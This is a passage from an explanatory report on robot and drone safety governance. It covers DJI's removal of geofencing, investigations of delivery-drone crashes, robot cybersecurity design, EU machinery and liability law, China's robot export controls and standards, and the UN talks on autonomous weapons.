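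In the meantime, the FAA continues to grant waivers. In November 2026, it allowed Skyways to fly a drone from the Louisiana coast to a Shell platform in the Gulf, according to dpa-AFX's *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026). A route over open water is a sensible place to start because few people are below it.

### Geofencing and DJI's decision

A geofence is a software boundary that a drone checks its position against. It can keep the drone inside a corridor or out of a forbidden area, and warehouse robots use the same idea to stay away from stairs. The drone has to react before it reaches the boundary. At 20 metres per second, with a position error of 5 metres, a delay of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs a margin of 5 + 10 + 40 = 55 metres, and more in a tailwind. If GPS gives the wrong position, the drone will apply the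 boundary in the wrong place.

For more than a decade, DJI voluntarily built geofences into its drones. These kept a drone out of certain zones, such as the area around a major airport, unless the pilot got DJI to unlock them. DJI ended this in the United States in January 2025. Its app now shows the FAA's official zones and warns the pilot, who can dismiss the warning and fly on, so following the FAA's rules is left to the pilot.

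DJI argued that the pilot is legally responsible for where a drone flies, and that no US rule required the company to enforce the zones. Its maps had also blocked lawful flights, including some by emergency services that had to wait for an unlock. Remote identification was now mandatory, so the authorities could find offenders themselves.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised the change and said there was substantial evidence that automatic geofencing had contributed to aviation safety. The change came days after a small DJI drone struck a firefighting aircraft over the Los Angeles wildfires and made a hole in its wing, which put the aircraft out of service while the fires were still burning.

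A geofence can stop a drone whose operator never checked the map, whereas remote identification helps only after the flight. Neither is much use against a determined offender, who can modify the software or buy another drone.

There is little evidence on how well DJI's old locks worked. CSIS reports that the National Football League counted more than 2,800 drones in restricted airspace near its stadiums in the 2023 season, up from about a dozen in 2017. The locks were still in force then, so they hadn't solved the problem, though there might have been more incursions without them. Drone sightings near airports rose sharply in 2026, after the locks had ended, but the reports don't show whether a geofence would have prevented those flights.

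A reasonable compromise would keep hard limits around a few places where a collision could kill many people, such as the approaches to large airports, and use warnings elsewhere. Emergency services would have a standing exemption. DJI removed such limits with an update and could restore them the same way. The maps would need constant maintenance. In May, the FAA (2026) proposed letting sites apply for their own drone restrictions if they can show a need, which would add many more zones.

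### Why delivery drones have crashed

Accident investigations show which operating conditions designers got wrong. Two of the earliest involved drones carrying medical samples between hospitals in Zurich. In January 2019, an electrical fault disrupted one drone's navigation, and it came down by parachute in the lake. That May, another drone's parachute opened, but the line connecting it to the drone broke, and the drone crashed near a group of kindergarten children. Nobody was hurt. Under SORA, a parachute like this one could have lowered the operation's ground risk class, which is why a parachute counts only with supporting evidence.

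Several drones have crashed at Amazon's test range near Pendleton, Oregon. In June 2021, a motor shut down as a drone switched from climbing to forward flight. The drone fell about 50 metres and started a brush fire. In December 2024, two of the company's newer MK30 drones fell there in light rain on the same day. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a software update had made the lidar, a laser sensor that measures height, more sensitive to rain. The lidar wrongly indicated that the drones had landed, so their software cut the motors in mid-air. An older model had switches on its legs that could have shown that the drones were still airborne, though Amazon disputed that removing them was the main cause.

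The MK30 drone was meant to operate in rain, but an update made this unsafe without anyone noticing. The failure happened on a test range and damaged only the drones. Updates like this are a problem for any rule that relies on limits declared before sale. A maker would have to test the limits again after each update that affects a sensor, even if the update seems unrelated to weather.

In October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other, and the NTSB opened an investigation. Amazon responded by inspecting its routes more closely for movable obstacles such as cranes. A crane can arrive the day after a route is surveyed, so the drone must either detect thin obstacles itself or have its route surveyed very often. Automatically suspending the route when the first drone disappeared might also have prevented the second crash.

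These cases are too few to give an accident rate. GAO reports that the NTSB had investigated 37 drone incidents in the United States since 2006, five of them collisions with crewed aircraft, but that count covers drones of all kinds, and many crashes never reach the NTSB. The proposed Part 108 might supply some of the missing data. It would require operators to report every loss of control and any damage above $500, and to keep records of each flight, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. The FAA could then divide crashes by flight hours and check whether a drone approved for the suburbs fails as rarely as its maker declared.

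## Security, misuse and weapons

A limit on speed or location protects people only while nobody can change it without permission. Suppose a factory robot may move at no more than 0.25 metres per second near people, and its maker stores that limit in a settings file that other computers on the factory network can edit. At this speed, the robot in the earlier example of speed-and-separation monitoring needed to keep about half a metre from people. If somebody on the network raises the limit to 1 metre per second, the robot needs 1.09 metres but still starts braking half a metre away, so it can hit someone even though its sensors and brakes work.

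Performance levels don't account for deliberate attacks, because they grade how often parts fail by accident. Accidental failures mostly affect one robot at a time, whereas an intruder might use a flaw in shared software to attack every robot in a fleet within the same hour. Duplicated circuits don't help if both channels accept the same false command.

Security researchers have found serious flaws in commercial robots, including humanoids and four-legged robots. Some of these flaws affected several models from one maker.

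Robot safety research has mostly concentrated on problems other than security. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 peer-reviewed studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most concern physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, and fewer deal with cybersecurity, standards or social and ethical questions. Because the review would miss work on the security of factory arms and flaws that researchers announced outside journals, it is better evidence of what humanoid engineers study than of what security experts know.

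### Design rules against interference

A robot should obey a command only if it can verify the sender. In one common method, the operator's device and the robot share a secret key. The device uses the key to calculate a short code from each command and sends both to the robot. The robot repeats the calculation and ignores the command if the codes differ. With a 128-bit code, a random guess has about one chance in 3.4 × 10³⁸ of being right. Each message also needs a running number so that the robot can reject copies of earlier commands. Every robot should have its own key, because otherwise anyone who extracted the key from one robot could command the rest.

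Software updates need a different method, since a secret stored in every robot is unlikely to stay secret. The maker signs each update with a private key that only it holds. The robot checks the signature with a public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. A signature shows where an update came from and that nobody has altered it, but a genuine update can still be dangerous. For example, Amazon itself issued the update that led its drones to cut their motors in light rain.

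Signed updates also make it harder to go back to an earlier version. A maker needs that option when an update causes accidents, but the earlier version may contain a security flaw that the update fixed. One solution is for the robot to accept only old versions on a current list signed by the maker.

The most valuable rule is probably to separate safety functions from the network. A small dedicated controller enforces the speed and force limits, and the networked computer can lower these limits but not raise them. Raising them requires someone to turn a key at the robot. An intruder could still steer the robot badly or make it useless, but couldn't make it exceed the limits. The drawback is that the maker has to send a technician to every robot to correct a mistake in the safety controller, which is acceptable for a short program that rarely changes.

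Self-balancing robots are harder to protect this way, because staying upright is itself a safety function and may depend on a learned controller that the maker updates every month. Even a stop command can be dangerous, because a robot that loses power can fall. If an intruder sends a false stop command to a thousand humanoids, they should all crouch, so the network must have no access to the control that cuts their power.

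Tamper detection is meant to catch interference by people with physical access to the machine. A switch under the cover can record that someone has opened it, and a log can record every change to the safety software. The FAA's remote identification rule already requires makers to build drones so that the identification function is harder to tamper with. But if a robot won't start after any unapproved repair, its owner depends on the maker for every repair and can no longer get the robot fixed if the maker closes. For minor changes, keeping a log for inspectors seems better than disabling the robot.

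Unique identifiers make the other rules easier to apply. With them, a maker can tell which robots have flawed software, and an owner can withdraw a stolen robot's access to the network. Global Times reports that China's proposed standard for humanoids would require a tamper-proof identifier, encrypted storage of biometric data such as face scans, and irreversible erasure of all data when an owner scraps the robot. A household robot carries cameras from room to room, so an intruder could spy on the household through them without moving the robot.

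### Security in standards and EU law

ISO 10218:2025, the standard for industrial robots, includes cybersecurity requirements that earlier editions lacked. They cover security only where it affects safety. A maker has to consider whether somebody could create a hazard by interfering with the robot, for example by changing a speed limit, but the requirements don't cover the theft of production data. ISO 10218 leaves much of the technical detail to other standards, such as the IEC 62443 series on industrial control systems.

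In the European Union, security becomes a legal condition of sale for machinery on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) starts to apply. Under its requirement on "protection against corruption", connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The maker must identify safety-critical software and data and protect them against accidental and deliberate changes. The machine must be able to show which safety software is installed and must collect evidence of any intervention in it, legitimate or not. A separate requirement on control systems covers "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" to create a hazard.

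The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) is broader, because it covers most products with software and a data connection, and protects data as well as people. It entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, makers who learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72. From 11 December 2027, new products must have secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale. Makers must also provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter.

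A humanoid that goes on sale in March 2027 will need protected safety software under the Machinery Regulation, but its maker won't yet have to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's design requirements. The act's reporting duty will still apply, as it does to products already on the market. The act also requires a company that is about to cease operations to tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, but it doesn't require anyone to take over the updates.

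### Owners who arm their robots

Authentication blocks commands from strangers, but it can't stop an owner from misusing a robot, because the owner is authorized to control it. An owner can tell the robot to do something harmful, which falls under its rules of conduct, or attach something harmful to its body.

On 6 October 2022, six robotics companies pledged in an open letter not to weaponise their general-purpose robots with advanced mobility, or the software that makes such robots possible, and not to support others in doing so. The companies were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. They said they would review customers' intended uses when possible and look into technical features that could reduce the risk. They also asked policymakers to prohibit misuse and other makers to join them.

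The pledge has large gaps. It has no inspections and no penalty for breaking it, and a customer can buy a robot second-hand without review. In the letter, the companies say they don't object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. The pledge also binds only its signatories. These did not include the American company Ghost Robotics, which a year earlier had displayed a four-legged robot with another firm's rifle on its back.

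The technical features are difficult as well. A robot can measure an extra 4 kilograms of load, but it can't distinguish a rifle from a camera by weight alone. A maker could leave out the mounting rails and power sockets that make attachments easy, but inspection companies buy these robots to attach cameras and gas detectors. The Danish blood-sample drone described earlier avoids the problem with a cargo bay that fits only the samples, but a general-purpose robot has to carry many kinds of equipment.

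Boston Dynamics then supported a bill in Massachusetts, filed in 2023, that would have banned the manufacture, sale and use of robots and drones carrying weapons. It had exceptions for the armed forces, their contractors and police bomb squads. The bill did not pass before the legislative session ended. Since 2018, a federal rule has banned anyone in the United States from flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without the FAA's authorisation, with a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. Unlike the pledge, this rule gives the police grounds to act, but neither makes a robot harder to arm.

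### China's export licences

Governments can also control who receives robots with military uses. On 30 November 2026, China announced that exporters will need a licence for certain legged robots from 29 December. The commerce ministry said it was imposing the controls because armies can use these robots for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026). A robot needs a licence if it meets any one of the criteria in the table.

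| Property | Walking robots | Robots with wheeled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | At least 80 kg with batteries and rated load, or 65 kg without batteries | Same |
| Temperature | Works stably at 55 °C or above, or at −30 °C or below | Same |
| Communication | Radio or satellite | Same |
| Top speed | At least 20 km/h | At least 25 km/h |
| Range | At least 15 km | At least 25 km |
| Longest jump | At least 60 cm | At least 100 cm |
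| Highest climb | At least 30 cm | At least 80 cm |

China's export controls on legged robots exempt most humanoids. According to the full text in IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制* (2026), the controls exclude one-legged and two-legged robots unless someone could join them into a controlled machine. But the controls on software and technology apply to every type of legged robot. A Chinese company could therefore export a finished humanoid without a licence but need one to sell abroad the system it uses to train humanoids, or the technology for a dexterous hand.

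Joints designed for the controlled robots also need a licence if their torque exceeds both 200 newton-metres and 100 newton-metres per kilogram of joint. A 200-newton-metre joint could hold up about 40 kilograms at the end of a half-metre leg.

China's export controls on advanced robots may have little practical effect. Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, points out in Head Topics' *China Tightens Export Controls on Advanced Robots Including Four-Legged Robot Dogs* that the measure requires licences rather than banning exports, and that many of Unitree's four-legged robots are small research models. A maker could also stay below a threshold by designing a robot that climbs 29 centimetres instead of 30. The customs rules partly address this by requiring exporters to declare the exact figures for robots that come close to a threshold.

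Safety may not be the only motive for China's export controls on robots. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology*, the controls could signal that China intends to use its near-monopoly in many robotics supply chains as leverage. Reuters also reports that China's defence industry has been speeding up research into military humanoids. The export licences limit robot sales to foreign armies but not to China's own armed forces.

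### Design requirements for autonomous weapons

Some machines are built to injure people. Designers can't make these weapons harmless, but they can try to ensure that they attack only what their commander intended. The best-known rules of this kind are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

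The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve each shot. The more specific requirements resemble those for civilian robots:

- The weapon must work as intended in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and tries to defeat it.
- It must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise break off or ask the operator for new instructions.
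- It needs safeties, protection against tampering and cybersecurity, to reduce the chance of unintended attacks or of an outsider taking control.
- Its controls must be understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Developers also have to retest the weapon after changes to its software. The 2012 edition barred semi-autonomous armed drones from choosing new targets by themselves if they lost their radio link. A delivery drone that loses its link heads for a landing site. In both cases, the designer has to decide in advance how the machine will respond.

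Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive is Defense Department policy, so a later administration can change it without a vote in Congress.

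### The limits under debate at the United Nations

For more than a decade, states have discussed international rules on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. A group of governmental experts (GGE) did most of the drafting. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), would have states make sure that the people responsible for such a weapon can anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks the weapon can carry out autonomously. The group's 2023 report had already called for similar limits.

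Invented numbers can illustrate what each limit does. Suppose a drone searches for tanks and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. Over countryside with 50 civilian vehicles, it would make this mistake in about one mission in 20. Over a city district with 5,000, it would make five such mistakes per mission on average. A geographical limit keeps the drone out of the district, and a cap of two attacks limits the damage if it strays there. The time limit matters because the commander's knowledge of the area goes out of date. A car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour can arrive from 30 kilometres away during a half-hour mission, but from only 5 kilometres away during a five-minute one.

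These limits serve the same purpose as a civilian robot's operating conditions, although a weapon's opponents will try to make the assumptions behind its design false. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wanted to keep requirements for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and for adequately predictable and reliable targeting (ICRC (2026)). It also wants any binding treaty to include two stricter limits: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and a rule that the rest may attack only military objectives by nature, such as tanks. A bridge would not qualify, because it becomes a military objective only through its use or location. Banning attacks on people would remove the hardest recognition problem, since a weapon would no longer have to tell a soldier from a civilian or recognize that a soldier is surrendering.

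The experts' final report, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do. The chair explained in that day's session that neither the designer's purpose nor the system's primary function matters, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. A maker therefore can't avoid the definition by describing the autonomous mode as secondary. The definition covers a weapon that picks individual targets when its operators name only a category, such as tanks, but not one that attacks a particular formation they have identified.

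To reach consensus, the chair removed a paragraph because some delegations thought its wording implied a treaty, while softer wording might have weakened existing obligations, according to United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria regretted the removal of this paragraph, which dealt with manufacturing among other issues. It later complained that a few delegations had forced further deletions and "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, as recorded in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

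### What the November conference decided

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The parties gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, since 163 states had supported negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

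Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Earlier in the year, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate based on the experts' text. Of these, 66 were parties to the convention, just over half of its membership, but any single party can block a decision.

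| State | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and others | Negotiate a binding treaty now |
| Russia | Existing law is sufficient, and each state should choose its own form of human control |
| United States | Opposed a mandate for a binding treaty, but looked for a compromise |
| Israel | Opposed a mandate for a binding treaty |
| China | Reportedly open to a new protocol; called for a mandate acceptable to all |
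| Türkiye | The experts' work must not become a step towards a binding treaty |

Russia argued at the September preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), diplomats told reporters that Russia's objections in November led to the cancellation of some formal sessions. Türkiye put on record that "control and human judgment" doesn't require constant direct control of a weapon, and that states needn't share source code or training data. Withholding code and data would make any treaty hard to verify, because an inspector can measure a drone's range from the outside but can't determine how it selects targets.

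The position of the larger European states is less clear. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which draws on the Guardian, describes European and NATO states as supporting a new protocol or being open to one, but also lists Britain, France and Germany among those that prefer a non-binding agreement.

States seem to disagree less about the engineering requirements in the December draft than about making them legally binding. The United States already requires its own weapons to keep to a commander's limits on time and area, both of which are in the draft, but it wouldn't commit to a treaty. A state that accepts a limit only as policy can waive it during a war, and other states have no legal means to stop it.

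The new mandate also requires consensus, so Russia or any other party could block the result in 2028. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officers want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions negotiated outside it and had a treaty by 2008. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter and might come sooner, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out.

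## Who should set and enforce the rules

Governments also have to decide whether to make design rules for civilian robots legally binding. The American humanoid maker Agility Robotics and the trade association A3 favour voluntary standards written by industry. The European Union relies on binding law, and China is preparing mandatory national standards. Wybe Labs, a company based in Norway and the United States, proposes independent certification followed by a separate approval for each place where a robot works.

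Governments could combine these approaches. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) recommends mandatory testing and certification, clearer liability rules and industry-led standards. But the four proposals give power to different people, as the table shows.

| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who checks the robot | When | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | Committees of makers, users and other experts | The maker, or a certifier it hires | Before sale, if at all | Customers may refuse it; regulators can act on serious hazards |
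| EU law | Legislators set the goals; standards bodies add the details | Usually the maker; an outside body for some learned safety functions | Before sale, with later inspections | Authorities can order a repair, withdrawal or recall |
| Chinese mandatory standards | The industry ministry, with makers among the drafters | Not yet settled for humanoids | From design to scrapping | Sales ban and fines |
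| ARC (Wybe Labs) | An AI laboratory for the model test; Wybe Labs for the rest | An independent body, then the operator of each site | Before work starts and throughout use | The robot loses its approval for that task and site |

To compare them, suppose a company wants to sell a 35-kilogram, two-legged humanoid to households starting in March 2027. It folds laundry, loads the dishwasher and carries things upstairs. A learned controller keeps it balanced, and the company updates the robot's software every month.

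### Voluntary standards and US workplace law

Peggy Johnson, who runs Agility, has made six recommendations to American policymakers, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). Most concern industrial policy, such as reducing dependence on Chinese magnets and helping small manufacturers pay for automation. On safety, she prefers voluntary standards and industry-led frameworks to binding regulation, and wants to build on existing work at ISO, ASTM and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A3, which publishes the American robot standards, similarly asked the government to support industry-driven standards in its 2025 proposal for a national robotics strategy.

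The argument for industry standards is that the engineers who build robots know best how they fail, and that a committee can revise a standard without waiting for Congress. Perlo and colleagues also think these standards can provide clarity until slower legislation arrives. The claim about speed is only partly convincing, because ISO's revision of its service robot standard had already taken more than four years by mid-2026.

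In American workplaces, a voluntary standard can have legal consequences. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no specific standard for robots, but a 1970 law gives employers a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a violation, OSHA must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause such harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it.

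Suppose a humanoid robot falls on a warehouse worker and breaks her leg. If a published standard says to keep people a certain distance from self-balancing robots, OSHA can use it as evidence that the industry recognised the hazard and had a remedy. Without a standard, the employer can argue that there was no agreed remedy. The maximum fine for a serious violation was about $16,500 in 2025, which is small for a company with a fleet of robots.

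The general duty binds employers, so it doesn't protect a family that buys a humanoid. In the United States, the company in the example could start selling in March 2027 without anyone's approval. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall if the robot proves dangerous, and the company must report any defect that could create a substantial hazard within 24 hours of learning about it. But the commission must rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own if the voluntary one would adequately reduce the risk and most makers are likely to follow it. An industry committee could therefore write the only detailed safety rules for American household robots.

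The main danger is that manufacturers write rules to suit themselves. A company that sells 60-kilogram humanoids is unlikely to vote for a 40-kilogram limit. Its engineers attend committee meetings as part of their job, unlike parents of toddlers. Le Fil Robotique notes that Agility has a commercial interest in shaping safety standards before regulation fixes them in place.

Defenders of voluntary standards can reply that makers also compete, so a company with a light robot would gain from a strict weight limit. The American National Standards Institute also normally limits any one interest group to a third of the seats on a committee that approves a safety standard. This reply is good for warehouses, because their operators have safety departments and can refuse to buy uncertified robots, but much weaker for homes, where buyers have neither the expertise nor a seat on the committee.

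### What EU law requires from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It sets essential safety requirements, such as stability and protection from moving parts, and leaves most technical details to standards. The maker assesses the risks, compiles the evidence, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the machine. National authorities can inspect machines on the market and order makers to correct or recall them.

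Some requirements apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", a phrase the regulation doesn't define. The clearest example is a robot that keeps learning in its owner's home. The maker must include in its risk assessment any hazards it can foresee from the robot's intended evolution. The control system must not make the robot act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must record data on safety-related decisions. People must be able to correct the robot at all times so that it stays safe.

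Requiring a defined task is awkward for generalist robots. The company in the example could define the task as "household chores", which rules out very little. It could instead list forty chores and make the robot refuse everything else, but customers might be disappointed.

For most machines, the maker may carry out the whole assessment itself. The main exception for robots is a safety function that uses machine learning and has self-evolving behaviour. In that case, a notified body (a testing organisation designated by a national government) must assess the system that provides the function, but not the rest of the robot.

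This gives makers a reason to separate safety functions from learned software. A notified body has to do the assessment if a self-evolving vision model detects people and slows the robot, but the maker can do it if a laser scanner with a fixed program has that job, even if a learned model decides how to fold the shirts. The maker of a wheeled robot could use the laser scanner design fairly easily. Separation is harder for the two-legged robot in the example, because staying upright is also a safety function and a learned controller provides it.

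It isn't clear whether this controller counts as self-evolving. The company trains it in a laboratory and freezes it before each release, so no robot learns in a customer's home. The company could argue that the behaviour therefore doesn't evolve, but a regulator could answer that it changes with each monthly release. The classification matters because a maker has to inform its notified body of any change that may affect an approved system's conformity, which could mean twelve reviews a year.

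The Machinery Regulation might not apply to this robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them, and a robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. Nobody has settled whether a humanoid that does the laundry is a household appliance. The EU listed the 2014 standard for personal care robots under the old Machinery Directive, which suggests that it regards them as machines. If the humanoid were an appliance, EU law would still require it to be safe, but the Regulation's requirements on self-evolving behaviour wouldn't apply.

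### How the AI Act fits in

The EU's AI Act originally applied to some of the same systems. It treated AI as high-risk if it was a safety component of a machine that an outside body had to assess. The maker of a person detector trained by machine learning would have had to satisfy both laws. In 2025, Perlo and colleagues called the overlap "confusing and tangled".

The EU has since amended the act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The May 2026 political deal behind the amendment was also meant to remove the overlap for machinery. Under it, the European Commission would add any AI requirements for machines through the Machinery Regulation instead of applying the AI Act to them directly.

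A humanoid that goes on sale in March 2027 therefore won't have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements at first. Other parts of the act will apply, such as the duty to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Le Fil Robotique points out that the postponement doesn't change the Machinery Regulation's start date.

### A law without finished standards

Le Fil Robotique summarises a 2026 guide, prepared for Robot Magazine, that covers five ISO texts on humanoids and legged mobile robots. ISO had published none of them when the guide was written. A company that wants to follow a standard for its walking robot will have to comply with the law before that standard exists.

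The EU's defenders can answer that makers never had to use standards, and that the Commission can adopt its own technical specifications if standards are missing and certain other conditions are met. A fixed date may also push the committees to finish.

How well this works depends on the hazard. Engineers know how to measure whether a joint can trap a finger, so a maker can produce convincing evidence without a standard for humanoids. Balance had no standard test when the IEEE study group reported in 2025. Two notified bodies could examine the same robot and disagree about whether it falls too often, and a small company would have to pay for the examination without knowing what result it needs. The EU should publish an interim balance test, even a crude one, before many such robots reach homes.

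### Liability as a complement

Safety rules apply before an accident, and liability law decides who pays afterwards. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires a maker to compensate people for harm from a defective product even if the maker wasn't careless. The directive treats software as a product and counts medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. It also takes into account that some products learn after sale, and a maker can be liable for a defect introduced by its update.

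The hardest part for an injured person is proving that a learned controller was defective. If the humanoid drops a pan of hot water on its owner, she can't inspect the controller, and might not learn anything useful if she could. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court presumes a defect if the company refuses, or if the robot broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may only have to show that a defect was likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

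If the maker is outside the EU, she can claim against its importer. That matters because most humanoids come from China.

An invented example shows why liability can't replace safety rules. Suppose padding a robot's arms costs €60 and would prevent one injury, worth €500,000 in compensation, for every 5,000 robots sold. Each unpadded robot causes an average of €100 in harm. A company that expects to pay for all of it will fit the padding. If only half of the injured people claim successfully, the company expects to pay €50 per robot and saves money by leaving the padding out. A company that expects to close within two years has even less reason to fit it.

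Mandatory rules make these claims easier to win, because under the directive a product that breaks one is presumed defective. An injured person can still cite a purely voluntary standard as evidence of what the maker should have done, but the presumption doesn't apply.

### China's move from guidance to mandatory standards

China published four documents on humanoid or intelligent robots in 2026, and only the last is meant to lead to binding product rules.

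| Date | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Framework for humanoid and embodied AI standards | Plan of what to standardise |
| 25 August | Proposal for at least 100 key standards by 2028 | Draft; comments closed on 23 September |
| 30 November | Ethical guidelines for research and development | Guidance |
| 2 December | Nine mandatory standards for humanoids | Proposals to start drafting |

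According to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026), the February framework has six parts: common basics, computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. More than 120 research institutions, companies and users helped write it. The August draft would add methods for grading what humanoids can do and common rules for identifying each robot, and it sets a target of more than 200 companies applying the standards, Xinhua reports.

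The November guidelines from China's science ministry cover how researchers develop robots. They require that people be able to pause or stop a robot and take control of it. Developers of companion robots should not try to make people spend more time with the robots or grow more emotionally attached to them, according to Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation*. ITHome's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则* adds that developers should reassess the risks after a major technical update, a gain in autonomy or a change in where people use the robot. The EU's rules on learned safety functions have a similar aim, but the Chinese guidelines aren't a mandatory product standard.

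Two days later, the industry ministry proposed the nine mandatory standards. One covers ethics, and others cover mechanical safety, electrical safety, chargers, the protection of sensitive data and recording systems, according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026). Chinese law forbids making, selling or importing a product that fails a mandatory standard. Authorities can confiscate products that break mandatory health and safety standards and fine the company up to three times the products' value.

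Each standard has an 18-month drafting period. If work starts in early 2027, the drafts will be ready around the middle of 2028, and makers will probably get some time to adapt after that. The household humanoid in the example could therefore go on sale in China more than a year before any of the nine standards takes effect. Its maker would have to follow China's general product laws but would not yet have to show that the robot falls safely.

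A maker can still prepare for some of the rules. Adding a button that turns off the robot's emotional mode would cost little in 2027. An identifier is also easy to add early. Beijing already has a platform that can give each humanoid a unique identity and track it from development to recycling, according to the Beijing government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). Guessing the limits in a future mechanical standard is much riskier, because the maker might have to redesign the body if the guess is wrong.

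### Speed and capture in China

The ministry gave the public about a week, until 9 December, to comment on the nine proposals. That is too short to consult widely on robot ethics, and the care homes and families who will live with these machines probably did not notice the announcement. N1's *Kina uvodi etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026) points out, however, that the ministry was asking only whether to start the projects. China's rules normally allow at least 60 days for comments on a draft mandatory standard. Whether the deliberation is adequate will depend on that later consultation, including whether the ministry publishes the objections and explains its answers.

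A more serious problem is that robot makers help write the rules. N1 lists UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot among the main drafters of the ethics standard, together with a state standards institute and Peking University. The wider standards committee has a similar membership. TechNode's *China unveils humanoid robot standards committee* (2025) reports that Unitree's founder and a co-founder of AgiBot became deputy chairs. An official from the industry ministry chairs the committee, but four of the five deputy chairs work for companies, according to MIIT's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026).

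Makers can still shape a standard when it is mandatory. They may even have more reason to, since a large maker could write its own design into a rule that its smaller competitors must obey. The ministry can overrule the companies, which no one on an American committee can do. But the ministry also promotes the humanoid industry, so it has reason to avoid rules that slow production.

N1 reports that the official plan for the ethics standard doesn't adopt any existing international standard. If the mechanical standard also differs from ISO's, a company that sells in both China and Europe may have to test two versions of the same robot.

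### Emotional dependence in British and Chinese rules

BS 8611, the British Standards Institution's guide to the ethical design of robots, takes another approach to the problems in China's ethics draft. The institution published it in 2016 and revised it in 2023. The guide extends the method of ISO 12100 beyond physical injury to ethical harm, which it defines as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. The hazards it covers include deception, loss of privacy and addiction to a robot.

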